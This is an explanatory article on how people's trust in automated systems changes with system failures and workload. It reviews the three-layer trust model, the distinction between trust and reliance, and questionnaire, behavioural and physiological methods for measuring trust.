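# Learned trust and situational trust in automation: how system failures and workload change an operator's trust

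## Trust, reliance and the three layers of trust in automation

Trust in automation is the attitude that an automated system will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable to it. It is a central topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, with research covering airline pilots, drivers, ships' crews and industrial plant operators. People's trust in a system changes as they work with it. One influential account attributes these changes to what the system has done so far and the conditions the person is currently working in.

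Suppose an alarm system monitors the pumps in a chemical plant. Early in an operator's shift, a pump overheats and no alarm sounds, but the operator happens to spot the temperature on a gauge. Three hours later, a colleague goes home ill and the operator takes over the colleague's screens, which doubles the operator's other tasks. The alarm system's reliability has not changed. Most people would guess that the missed fault lowers the operator's trust in the alarm. The effect of the extra tasks is much harder to guess. An operator with no time to look at gauges might trust the alarm more, trust it less, or trust it as much as before and simply stop checking.

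### Attitude and behaviour

The definition above follows Lee and See (2004), whose review *Trust in automation* drew on research from organisational studies to neurology. They found that earlier definitions conflicted. Some writers treated trust as an expectation, others as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, and others as the state of vulnerability that results from acting. Lee and See resolved this with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this framework, trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so trust doesn't always lead to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

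Reliance means using the automation or leaving it in control. Compliance means acting on an alert, prompt or recommendation from it. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, separated the two as different responses to a warning system. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019), the operator complies with an alarm by acting when it sounds, and relies on it by refraining from action while it stays silent. An operator who relied on the alarm would have missed the overheated pump. That failure is weak evidence about whether to comply the next time the alarm sounds.

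Neither word says anything about what is going on in the operator's head. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) makes a virtue of this, since behaviour is there to observe and trust is not. But it does mean that behaviour is a poor stand-in for trust. In *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants received advice from an automated aid and could take it or reject it. Their ratings of trust correlated with their compliance at r = 0.45. Squaring that figure gives about 0.20, so differences in trust account for roughly a fifth of the differences in compliance and leave nearly 80% to other things. (Some of the remainder is presumably noise, because a questionnaire captures trust imperfectly.)

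Workload is probably one of those other things. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), an operator under very high workload is likely to rely on an automated assistant even without trusting it. If so, researchers cannot tell how the extra tasks affected the control-room operator's trust from a record of how often the operator looks at the gauges. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, call trust a latent variable, meaning that researchers can only infer it from questionnaires, behaviour or bodily signals.

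### Failure rate, workload and calibration

The failure rate is the share of occasions on which the automation errs, and reliability is the share on which it does not. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) used a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. Its automatic inspection was 90% reliable in good weather and 50% reliable in bad weather, so its failure rates were 10% and 50%. An experimenter can set these rates exactly, but the operator usually sees only individual successes and failures and has to form an impression from those.

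Task load and workload differ in a similar way. Task load is the set of demands that a job or an experimenter places on the operator, such as the number of simultaneous tasks. Workload is the mental effort the operator experiences in meeting those demands. The colleague's departure doubled the number of other tasks but did not necessarily double the effort, and a veteran and a trainee at the same desk could experience very different workloads.

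Self-confidence is the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the automation. Okamura and Yamada give it a place in a small piece of notation. Let $P_{auto}$ be the probability that the automation succeeds at a task, $P_{trust}$ the user's estimate of that probability, and $\hat{P}_{man}$ the user's estimate of their own chance of success by hand. They infer from a user's decision to rely on the drone that

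$$P_{trust} > \hat{P}_{man}$$

and from a decision to inspect by hand that the inequality runs the other way. This makes trust a probability estimate, which in Lee and See's scheme is closer to a belief than to an attitude, but it has the merit of being exact. It also exposes a difficulty. Workload appears nowhere in the inequality. Anyone who applied the rule to the control room would have to read an overloaded operator's neglect of the gauges as a rise in trust or a fall in self-confidence, when the operator may only be short of time.

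Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system ($P_{trust}$) and how well it performs ($P_{auto}$). Trust is well calibrated when $P_{trust} = P_{auto}$; a higher $P_{trust}$ is over-trust and a lower one is under-trust. Lee and See give examples of both errors. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit those controllers could have brought.

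Lee and See also call for temporal specificity, meaning that trust should follow moment-to-moment changes in the automation's capability as well as its long-run average. This does not require trust in the alarm to change when the operator's other tasks double, because the alarm's capability has not changed. A change in trust would need some other justification, such as a change in the consequences of a missed fault.

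### Hoff and Bashir's three layers

The best-known attempt to organise the reasons why trust varies is Hoff and Bashir's (2015) *Trust in automation*, a review that shares its main title with Lee and See's. Hoff and Bashir reviewed empirical research from January 2002 to June 2013. They included a paper only if it reported an experiment in which people interacted with an automated system to achieve a goal, and only if the researchers had measured a relationship between another variable and trust "or a trust-related behavior". That left 101 papers containing 127 studies. Because the second condition let in experiments that recorded only what participants did, part of the evidence behind their model of trust may be evidence about reliance rather than trust.

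Hoff and Bashir (2015) used these studies to develop a model with three layers: dispositional, situational and learned trust. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) and *Trust Calibration in IDEs* (Borg, 2024) both trace the layers to earlier work by Marsh and Dibben. Hoff and Bashir linked the layers to experiments on automation and divided learned trust into an initial part, which exists before the person uses the system, and a dynamic part, which develops during use.

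The table shows what belongs in each layer. It combines Borg's summary of the model with the one McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) give in *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*.

| Layer | Meaning | What makes it vary |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositional trust | A person's lasting tendency to trust automation in general | Culture, age, gender, personality |
| Situational trust | Trust that depends on present conditions | In the surroundings: type and complexity of the system, task difficulty, workload, risk. In the person: self-confidence, expertise in the subject, mood, attentional capacity |
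| Initial learned trust | Trust in a particular system before using it | Experience of similar systems, reputation, knowledge of the technology |
| Dynamic learned trust | Trust in a particular system that changes during use | The system's performance as the person sees it |

The evidence that dispositional trust amounts to gullibility is weak. Lee and See report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See cautiously suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do.

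There is no separate row for design features such as a system's appearance or style of communication. As McGrath and colleagues describe the model, these features matter to learned trust only to the extent that people think they affect performance. Workload is listed among the features of the surroundings, but the effort an operator experiences is a state of the person, so task load would fit better there.

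A road study by Beggiato and colleagues, described by Walker and colleagues, shows the shift from initial to dynamic learned trust. Fifteen drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead, first read about it in the owner's manual. Any trust they had at that point was initial learned trust. They then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first session, levelled off by the fifth and showed no substantial decline afterwards.

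In Borg's simplified diagram of the model, dynamic learned trust and reliance form a loop. The person's reliance on the automation affects how well the work goes, and observing the result changes the person's dynamic learned trust, which in turn changes reliance. In the diagram, situational factors can shape trust, and they can also affect reliance directly.

Researchers still use the three-layer model. *Remotely seeing is believing* (Jin, Xiao and Hyde, 2026) measured all three layers in about 80 people who watched videos of self-driving cars and other machines. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) draws on the model in a study of students who delegate tasks to a general-purpose AI agent.

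### Failures, workload and the line between the layers

On a simple reading of the model, failures affect dynamic learned trust and workload affects situational trust. In the control room, the silent alarm would change the operator's dynamic learned trust, and the colleague's departure would change their situational trust. The claim about failures is close to common sense, and the open questions are mostly how far trust falls and how fast it recovers. The claim about workload is much less secure, because the two reviews classify workload differently. Lee and See count workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation as influences on behaviour that researchers risk confusing with trust. Hoff and Bashir list workload and self-confidence among the factors that change trust itself. An operator who stops checking the gauges when workload rises may therefore trust the alarm more, or may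 rely on it more with trust unchanged, and Borg's diagram allows for both.

Workload is also only one of many situational factors, and evidence about another factor does not carry over to it. Pearson and colleagues (2016) treated workload and perceived risk as separate situational factors in the same experiment. Risk had a fairly clear effect in *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), where 40 people used a driving simulator with automation that drove but could require them to take over. In the high-risk drive, they reported lower trust, took manual control more often and monitored the road more than in the low-risk drive. Trust and behaviour changed together, as one would expect if a situational factor affects behaviour through trust.

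The high-risk drive, however, combined heavy rain, poor visibility and money at stake with four slight swerves of the car towards the lane marking. The automation itself made the swerves, and a driver could reasonably learn from them. The drop in trust may therefore be partly a change in learned trust rather than situational trust, and comparing the two drives cannot show how much.

Walker and colleagues, who use the model in research on automated driving, find the lack of a clear line between situational and learned trust "problematic". In their account, situational trust depends partly on how the system behaves in the situation at hand, and dynamic learned trust builds up through a series of such situations. They prefer to separate the expectations people bring to a system from the calibration that follows once they use it, which groups situational and dynamic learned trust together. Jin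 and colleagues also include perceived performance among the influences on situational trust. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (2021) goes further and treats reliability as something experimenters vary to change the situation, though it describes the layers as "not completely separable".

If a failure counts as part of the situation, the missed fault in the control room changes situational trust by definition, and the two-part claim can't be tested. Testing it requires defining situational trust more narrowly, as the part of trust that changes when conditions change but the system's performance stays the same. Some conditions are hard to classify even under this definition. Bad weather in Okamura and Yamada's simulator was a present condition, but it also raised the drone's failure rate from 10% to 50%. Extra tasks for an operator don't affect how an alarm works, so workload is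 a cleaner test than weather, provided the operator still has time to notice when the alarm fails.

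## Why failures and workload should affect trust differently

The main reason to expect failures and workload to affect trust differently is that a failure, such as a missed fault, is evidence about the alarm, while extra work, such as covering for a colleague who went home ill, is not. An operator can learn from a failure and should still remember the next day what they learned. Extra work changes only the conditions in which they use the alarm, so any effect on trust should end when the work does. This argument may be too simple, because a busy operator also has less opportunity to learn.

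### How operators learn from a failure

Walker and colleagues describe a loop between reliance and learned trust. A driver relies on the car as much as their mental model of its behavior warrants, watches what happens, and adjusts the model. On the first drive, the model comes entirely from manuals, news and hearsay, so initial and dynamic learned trust are the same at that point. The control-room operator goes through the same loop. They expect an overheating pump to set off the alarm, but when they see a hot gauge and hear nothing, they expect less of the alarm next time.

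The operator has to decide what caused the failure before adjusting the expectation. A maintenance crew may have unplugged the pump's sensor, in which case the alarm is as reliable as before. Or the alarm's temperature threshold may be too high, so that it will miss faults on every pump. *The more you know* (2019) makes a similar distinction in automated driving between a system malfunction and a system limitation, which occurs when the road or the conditions fall outside what the car's designers planned for. People seem to treat such causes differently. Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021), in *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, cite a study by Luo and colleagues in which errors inside the car, such as a sensor error, reduced trust more than external problems such as roadblocks.

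The presumed cause also determines how far the loss of trust spreads. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for the degree to which a person trusts each part or mode of a system separately. If an alarm misses a fault in one pump, an operator with high functional specificity might stop trusting it for that pump but still trust it for the others. With low specificity, the operator would lose trust in the whole system.

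This helps explain why operators judge automation more harshly when it fails on easy tasks than when it fails on difficult ones. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, cite Madhavan and colleagues (2006) for this result. In Madhavan's first experiment, people looked for targets using an automated aid that missed targets either on easy trials or on difficult ones. Those whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where it missed nothing. Their overall performance suffered as a result.

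A failure on an easy task surprises the operator more than a failure on a hard one, and the operator cannot blame the task's difficulty. Lee and See point out that people also use a system's performance to draw conclusions about its internal mechanisms, which they call its process. An aid that misses something anyone could see presumably doesn't work the way its users imagined, so they have little reason to trust it with hard cases either. This inference is reasonable, but it can be wrong, because the tasks that are hard for a machine may differ from those that are hard for a person.

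The revised expectation outlasts the event because it changes with new evidence rather than with time. Suppose the operator keeps a rough mental tally and has seen the alarm catch nine faults out of ten, so they expect it to catch 90%. After the missed pump, the tally is nine out of eleven, or about 82%, and it doesn't change just because three hours or three weeks pass. To get back to 90%, the operator has to see the alarm catch nine more faults in a row, which takes nine weeks if the plant has one fault a week.

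Real operators forget things, and they weigh failures and successes unequally. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied people using an aid for identifying and managing faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust more than its correct recommendations did. Trust would then take longer to recover than the tally of failures and successes suggests. It could also recover all at once, without any new successes, if the operator finds out the next morning that someone had unplugged the sensor, because the failure would no longer count against the alarm.

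### What extra work might do to trust

Workload's effect on trust is less obvious, and one can reasonably argue that it raises trust, lowers it, or leaves it unchanged.

An operator's need to depend on automation could explain why trust rises with workload. According to Lee and See, trust takes the place of supervision when direct observation becomes impractical. An operator with twice as many screens cannot supervise the alarm and has to depend on it. Depending on something they doubt may be uncomfortable, so they may come to trust it more. Lee and See's point doesn't fully support this explanation, however, because people who cannot check a system may rely more on the trust they already have without gaining more of it.

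Workload could also raise trust without any discomfort, by hiding failures. An operator who never looks at the gauges won't discover the faults that the alarm missed. Walker and colleagues similarly argue that doing other things while the car drives may be a barrier to calibration, because it keeps the driver from observing the car. They also note, citing Beggiato and colleagues, that limitations drivers never encounter on the road drop out of their mental models.

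The argument that workload lowers trust also starts from reduced checking. In *Task priority reduces an adverse effect of task load on automation trust*, Sato, Islam and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 34 people who did three tasks at once in a simple flight simulator. In one task, they monitored four engine gauges with the help of a warning light that was right 70% of the time. When a separate joystick task became harder, participants spent less of their time looking at the gauge display (11%, down from 13%). Their average trust in the light's performance fell from 44.2 to 41.6 on a scale from 5 to 60, although a second trust questionnaire showed no clear effect. Sato and colleagues suggest that participants underrated the light because they saw too little of its behaviour to judge it well.

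Checking less might raise trust or lower it, probably depending on the kind of error. When a system misses a fault, it gives no warning, so an operator who doesn't check won't know about the error. But the warning light in this experiment never missed a fault. All its errors were false alarms, 12 in each block against 28 true ones. Perhaps participants who glanced too briefly at the gauges sometimes took a true alarm for a false one, which would make the light seem less reliable than it was.

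This explanation has a weakness. Sato and colleagues told half of the participants to prioritize the joystick task. That group looked at the gauges less than the other group, and there was no substantial evidence that making the joystick task harder affected the two groups' looking differently. Yet the priority group's average trust was 42.8 in both the easy and the hard condition. If looking less were enough to lower trust, this group's trust should also have fallen when the task got harder. Sato and colleagues suggest that the instruction may have kept participants from shifting attention to the light as load changed.

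Workload might also lower trust by making the operator feel more vulnerable to the automation's failures. Walker and colleagues argue that calibration involves perceived behavioural control over automation, meaning the expectation that the system will do its job and that the person can take over if it doesn't. An operator in a quiet control room has a fair chance of catching what the alarm misses, but one with twice the screens has much less chance, so the same failure is more likely to ruin a pump. It is debatable whether the resulting unease counts as lower trust, because the operator may think as well of the alarm as before and be more worried about the consequences.

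Workload may instead change reliance without changing trust. Suppose the operator thinks the alarm catches 80% of faults and their own checks catch 95%. On a quiet shift they check the gauges, because their checks catch more faults and they have time to do them. On a busy shift, checking the gauges takes time from the colleague's screens, so they rely on the alarm, though they still think it catches 80% of faults. Lower self-confidence can have the same effect. If the operator realises that their hurried checks catch only 70% of faults, the alarm becomes the better option even though their trust in it hasn't changed.

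Sato, Jackson and Yamani (2024), in *Number of interrupting events influences response time in multitasking*, report roughly this pattern. The number of interruptions affected how fast people responded but did not affect their trust. The match is only rough because response time does not measure reliance, and a slower response may just mean that the person was busy.

All of these accounts could explain why an operator stops looking at the gauges, so researchers need to measure trust separately and track it after the busy period ends.

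### Timescales and the persistence test

Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues sort the layers of trust by timescale. They place situational processes on a scale of seconds or minutes, learned ones on hours or days, and dispositional ones on years or decades. Workload belongs to the short timescale, along with perceived risk, reaction times to unexpected events and the decision to keep the automation on or take over. For the intermediate timescale, they recommend looking at patterns of behaviour and at how well people's decisions turn out over a whole session. The long timescale covers factors such as personality, general experience and culture, which researchers can measure with surveys.

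The classification can help researchers avoid fitting models of slow processes to data from fast ones, a mistake that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues say some researchers make. Their example is a model of trust in a robot that includes a person's prior beliefs about whether the automation will succeed. They regard these beliefs as intermediate or long-term, but the data came from trials only seconds or minutes apart.

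Taken strictly, these timescales would rule out most laboratory work on failures, since a session usually lasts about an hour. They would also be hard to reconcile with the same review's remark that learned trust may shift when a system suddenly fails. An operator who sees a hot gauge and a silent alarm learns something within a second or two. Workload is not always brief either, because an understaffed control room can be busy for months. The timescales make more sense as claims about how long a change in trust lasts once its cause has gone. That reading suggests a test, although Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues do not put it in these terms. A workload effect should vanish when the load is removed, while a failure effect should persist after the automation returns to normal.

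Operators might rate their trust in the alarm at 70 out of 100 on a quiet shift, then at 60 when their tasks double. If the rating returns to 70 once the extra tasks are gone, the drop was situational. If it stays at 60, the operators have probably learned something about the alarm, or think they have. A failure should cause a lasting drop of this kind.

In this test, the experimenter has to control what operators see between the ratings. If the alarm catches several faults after its failure, trust may recover because of the new evidence, which would look just like a situational effect wearing off. The mixture of successes and failures should also stay the same when operators are busy, because a different mixture would teach them something different about the alarm. A comparison group with constant load and no failures would help too, since trust may drift with practice or boredom. Operators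 who remember their last rating may also repeat it, which would make any effect look more durable than it is.

The experiment on the warning light shows how quickly this gets complicated. If Sato and colleagues are right that busy participants formed a mistaken impression of the light, the cause was workload but the effect was a change in learned trust. It should then persist after the load has gone, until the participants have watched the light for long enough to correct it. There is a small hint of this in the procedure. Participants filled in the trust questionnaires after each 20-minute block, when the joystick task had already stopped, so an effect that existed only under load should have been gone by then. (Unless they were answering from memory about how the block had felt, which is quite possible.)

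The persistence test therefore separates failures from workload less neatly than it first seems to, but it can distinguish between explanations of a workload effect. If trust changes because operators need the automation or feel exposed, the change should end with the busy period. If it changes because they check the automation less, the change should carry over into the quiet period that follows.

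### Objections to separating the layers

Some researchers would reject the test because they use the words differently. Ayoub and colleagues use "dynamic situational trust" for ratings people gave after each of a series of driving videos in which an automated car coped or failed, and they count system performance among the situational factors. They also cite, as a finding about situational trust, a study by Hergeth and colleagues in which drivers' trust in the automation rose steadily from the first takeover request to the eighth. That rise looks very much like learning. In this usage, failures would be expected to change situational trust, and a lasting change would not show that the trust was of another kind.

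This disagreement is mostly about labels. Readers of the literature may mistake a finding about failures for one about workload, but the labels don't change the facts. Without either label, researchers can still ask whether a failure affects trust for longer than a busy hour does.

Walker and colleagues hold that learned trust builds up through one situation after another. If so, situational and learned trust are stages of a single process, and one could hardly change without eventually changing the other.

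*Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* also expresses doubt that the layers can be fully separated, and treats the influence of reliability over time as partly situational and partly learned. This fairly describes the experiments it reviews, but those experiments may not be a good guide to whether the layers can be separated. Most of the eleven studies recorded brain activity while people saw correct and incorrect responses from algorithms at different rates of reliability. An experiment that varies only reliability cannot separate the effects of reliability from those of workload, whatever brain activity it records.

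The objection that seems hardest to answer is that a failure is itself part of a situation. When the alarm misses the overheating pump, the operator does not just receive a piece of evidence about the alarm. They get a fright, they may be annoyed, and they now have a pump to deal with on top of everything else. The failure has raised their workload. A busy period, for its part, can affect what the operator learns. Each event can plausibly have both kinds of effect:

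| Event | Effects that should fade | Effects that should last |
|---|---|---|
| The alarm misses a fault | Fright, annoyance, the extra work of dealing with the pump | A lower expectation of the alarm |
| The operator's other tasks double | A greater need for the alarm, a greater fear of its failing | A mistaken or outdated impression of the alarm, from watching it less |

The layers are meant to describe what makes an operator's trust vary, not separate mental states. Hoff and Bashir present them as layers of variability, and Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues speak of sources of variability. A farmer's wheat yield varies with the soil and the rain, and we can ask how much it would change in a drier year without dividing the harvest into wheat from the soil and wheat from the rain. In the same way, the operator has one attitude to the alarm, and researchers can ask how much it would change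 after a missed fault or on a busier shift. A missed fault also makes the shift busier, so experimenters have to find a way of varying one without the other, but the question is still meaningful.

The effect of a failure on trust might depend on workload, just as the effect of fertiliser on yield can depend on rainfall. A busy operator might not notice that the automation had missed a fault, and so lose no trust. Or the operator might notice but have no time to find out that someone had unplugged the sensor, and so lose far more trust than on a quiet day. If failures and workload do interact like this, an experiment that varied only one of them would give a result that held only for the conditions tested.

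## How learned and situational trust are measured

None of the common questionnaires, behavioural measures or bodily signals gives separate scores for learned and situational trust. Researchers mostly have to infer which of the two has changed by considering when they took the measurement and what happened just before it.

### The Jian checklist

The most widely used questionnaire is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It has 12 statements about a system, which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Seven are favourable (for example, that the system is dependable) and five are unfavourable (for example, that it is deceptive). According to Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*, Jian and colleagues had participants rate how closely various words were related to trust or distrust.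 The two sets of ratings had a strong negative correlation, so Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust were opposite ends of one scale. Researchers who accept this reverse the scores on the unfavourable statements and combine all 12 into a single score.

Later evidence counts against a single scale. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people two videos, one of a chatbot and one of an automated car. In one video the system worked, and in the other it failed. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. Wright and colleagues found the same two factors in 503 completed checklists from six US Army studies. Walker and colleagues warn that a second factor often appears simply because people respond differently to negatively worded items. Whether or not the second factor is real,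 the split is between favourable and unfavourable statements, so it doesn't help to separate learned trust from situational trust.

The checklist's statements don't refer to any particular occasion. Ayoub and colleagues see this as a limitation for studying trust that depends on context, but it suits learned trust. Beggiato and colleagues used the checklist in their road study of adaptive cruise control. The checklist is not a pure measure of learned trust, however, because a control-room operator who fills it in after a hectic shift may be thinking mainly of that shift. Ratings of some statements also seem unlikely to change with the alarm's record. For example, an operator who sees the alarm miss a hot pump has little reason to call it deceptive. Another statement is about familiarity with the system, which grows with use even if the system keeps failing. In the analysis by Wright and colleagues,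 that statement had the least in common with the others.

Researchers can also use a different questionnaire for each layer. *Under pressure*, a study of 37 people in a simulated automated car, used a 19-item scale for dispositional trust, a six-item scale for situational trust, and two questions of its own for learned trust. These labels are debatable. The 19-item scale covers reliability and competence, which people can judge partly from experience with the system. One of the learned-trust questions was whether participants would recommend that someone else trust the car, and a single bad drive could easily change the answer.

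### Ratings repeated during a task

A 12-item checklist is too slow to repeat every minute, so researchers who want to follow trust through a task often use a single rating. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025) had 12 people supervise an automated system that judged whether satellite data showed troop movements. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants used a slider to rate their agreement with the statement "I trust this autonomous system". Each person did six six-minute trials on each of four days, which produced 2,304 ratings in total.

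Testing whether a change in trust persists requires repeated ratings, because researchers cannot tell from a single rating whether trust recovers when a busy period ends. But pausing the task to collect a rating also relieves participants of their other work while they rate their trust. The instructions also affect the ratings. Rindfuss and colleagues told participants to base their ratings on how the system performed on the current task, which probably led them to focus on its successes and failures rather than on how busy they felt.

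The slider ratings agreed well with scores on the Jian checklist, which participants completed after each trial (adjusted R² = 0.72). This supports the average level of the ratings, but participants completed the checklist only every six minutes, so researchers can't use it to check changes between slider ratings made 45 seconds apart. Walker and colleagues advise researchers to use single-item ratings only when they have no alternative.

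### The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving

Holthausen (2020) created a questionnaire specifically for situational trust in *Development and validation of the situational trust scale for automated driving (STS-AD)*, reasoning that different types of trust respond to different influences. Drivers usually rate its six statements on a seven-point scale right after a drive or a video. The table shortens the statements as worded in *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022).

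| Item | Statement | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | I trusted the automation in this situation | Anything that affects trust |
| Performance | I would have done better than the vehicle | The vehicle's performance and the driver's self-confidence |
| Other activities | The vehicle did well enough for me to do other things | The vehicle's performance |
| Risk | The situation was risky | The surroundings, and anything dangerous the vehicle did |
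| Judgment | The vehicle's judgment was safe | The vehicle's performance |
| Reaction | The vehicle reacted appropriately to its surroundings | The vehicle's performance |

Agreement with the performance and risk statements counts against trust, so researchers reverse those scores. (Ayoub and colleagues used a version in which the vehicle's judgment was *unsafe*, which needs reversing as well.)

Four of the six statements are about how well the vehicle drove (performance, other activities, judgment and reaction), and none mentions workload. A failure should worsen the answers to those four, and probably the risk rating too. Scharowski and colleagues separately asked people to rate how risky each video was, from 0 to 100. The average was 39 when the automated car drove safely and 89 when it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

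Failures affect scores on the scale. In Holthausen's first validation study, scores differed between a video of a near-failure and videos without one, and in the experiment by Ayoub and colleagues, they rose and fell with the car's accuracy. The scale is therefore a poor measure of situational trust in the narrower sense, which excludes changes caused by the system's performance.

Workload could also distort the score. A driver busy with other tasks may doubt that they would have done better than the car, and so disagree more strongly with the performance statement. Their score would then rise even though their opinion of the car had not improved. Researchers could detect this by reporting the six answers separately, since the performance answer would change without a change in the trust answer.

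It is also unclear how much the scale adds to the Jian checklist. Holthausen concluded that situational trust is separable from general trust in automation. Scharowski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between situational trust and the checklist's trust items, using Holthausen's scale for the car and a more general version for the chatbot. They inferred that the questionnaires measure different things because the correlation was below 1. That inference seems weak, because random error would keep the correlation below 1 even if the questionnaires measured the same thing. However, half of the videos showed failures, which would have lowered both scores together, so the correlation is a poor guide to what would happen if only workload changed.

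### Competence and safety in a maritime study

Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation*, found two groupings in seafarers' answers that look at first like learned and situational trust. The 26 seafarers watched a simulated autonomous ship, which an experienced operator was steering out of view, avoid a vessel approaching from its right. The ship turned either right, as the rules of navigation require, or left. In some runs it turned unusually early or at the last moment, but it never collided.

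After each run, the seafarers answered one question on each of five dimensions of trust:

- **Dependability:** how far they could count on the ship to avoid collisions in this scenario
- **Predictability:** how predictable its behaviour was by standard maritime practice
- **Anthropomorphism:** how closely it behaved like a well-trained human operator
- **Faith:** how far they believed it could cope with all collision situations
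- **Safety:** how unsafe they felt during the whole manoeuvre

Song and colleagues then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together. The first four dimensions formed one factor, which they named "System Competence", and it accounted for 67.6% of the variance. Safety alone formed a second factor, "Situational Safety", which accounted for 20.6%.

In an analysis of five equally weighted questions, each question contributes 20% of the total variance, so the factor with 20.6% reflects little more than the safety question. That question was also the only one worded negatively, so a high answer meant low trust. Some seafarers may have misread it, which would make their answers to it inconsistent with their other answers for reasons unrelated to trust. Situational Safety correlated significantly with trust ratings only for the first stage of the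 run, while System Competence had correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Song and colleagues suggest that participants took safety for granted in a controlled experiment. This is plausible, but a misread question would produce much the same pattern.

System Competence and Situational Safety match learned and situational trust only loosely. System Competence includes both faith, which goes beyond the present run as learned trust should, and dependability, which is explicitly about "this scenario". Feeling unsafe is close to perceived risk, which is only one of many situational factors. The seafarers only watched, so the study has no evidence about workload. Factor analysis also shows only which answers vary together, not what made them vary. To test whether Situational Safety is in fact situational, researchers would have to change the situation without changing the ship's competence and see whether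 only the safety answer changed.

### Reliance as a proxy for trust

Researchers can record operators' behaviour without interrupting them. Common measures are how long operators leave the automation engaged, how often they override it and how often they check it. These measures can be informative when conditions stay the same. Walker and colleagues cite a study by Hergeth and colleagues that found a strong relationship between drivers' reported trust in an automated car and how often they monitored it.

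When workload rises, operators can rely more on automation without trusting it more, because they have less time to check it, notice fewer errors to override and avoid taking on more work. Suppose that 90% of operators whose trust in an alarm has risen would check the gauges less often. On a busy shift, 80% of operators whose trust hasn't changed might also check less, so seeing an operator check less multiplies the odds that their trust has risen by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. On a quiet shift, only 20% of operators with unchanged trust might check less, and the same observation would multiply the odds by 4.5. These percentages are invented, but reduced checking is weak evidence of increased trust whenever most busy operators would check less anyway.

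Some behavioural measures can also change with the failure rate even when behaviour stays the same. Ayoub and colleagues paused each driving video before the car acted and asked participants whether they wanted to take over. Their "agreement fraction" is the share of videos in which participants chose correctly, either by taking over before a failure or by leaving the car alone before a success. Someone who never takes over relies on the car completely, but scores 95% if it fails in one of 20 videos and 70% if it fails in six. The share of videos in which people take over would not have this problem.

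### Inferring trust from actions and bodily signals

Some researchers try to predict people's self-reported trust so that they can track it without asking. Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, used what they call embedded measures, which come from actions operators already take as part of the task. Fifteen people docked a simulated spacecraft and then chose a voltage setting with advice from an automated system that was right 75% of the time. The embedded measure of trust was how many seconds they took to confirm the setting. People who took longer tended to report lower trust on the Jian checklist.

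To judge such predictions, Kintz and colleagues used a statistic called Q². Let $y_i$ be a trust rating that the researchers kept out of the data used to fit the model, $\hat{y}_i$ the model's prediction of it, and $\bar{y}$ the average rating. Then

$$Q^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

A perfect model has a Q² of 1. A model that does no better than always guessing the average has a Q² of 0, and a worse one has a negative Q². Confirmation time alone predicted almost nothing, with a Q² of 0.07 for unseen trials and −0.02 for unseen people. Adding information about the task and about each person's background and attitude to automation raised these to 0.55 and 0.48.

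Rindfuss and colleagues used far more data. They recorded heart activity, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, and electrical activity and blood oxygen in the brain, and combined these with participants' clicks and background questionnaires. They fitted the model to five of the six trials in each session and used it to predict the slider ratings in the remaining one. Over ten random splits of the data, Q² averaged 0.64, which means that the squared errors added up to 36% of what guessing the average rating every time would have produced. On a slider from 0 to 1, the typical error was about 0.13, which implies that guessing the average would have been off by about 0.21.

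This is a good result for those 12 people, but the data used to fit the model included all of them. Some gave consistently high ratings and others consistently low ones, so a model could do fairly well just by learning each person's usual level. With an average of 320 predictors, this model had plenty of scope to do that. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that predictions get worse when they leave out all of a person's data, and they defer a proper assessment on unseen participants to future work. The candidate predictors also went beyond unobtrusive measures to include participants' own ratings, after each trial, of how much they had relied on the system's recommendation.

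Workload also complicates measurement because it affects many of the same signals as trust. Rindfuss and colleagues say it affects their measures of how participants divided their attention between the automated system and a second task. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, used brain activity and eye tracking partly because trust and workload are hard to separate in behaviour. But the clearest change they found in brain activity was over the frontal region, which they associate with workload.

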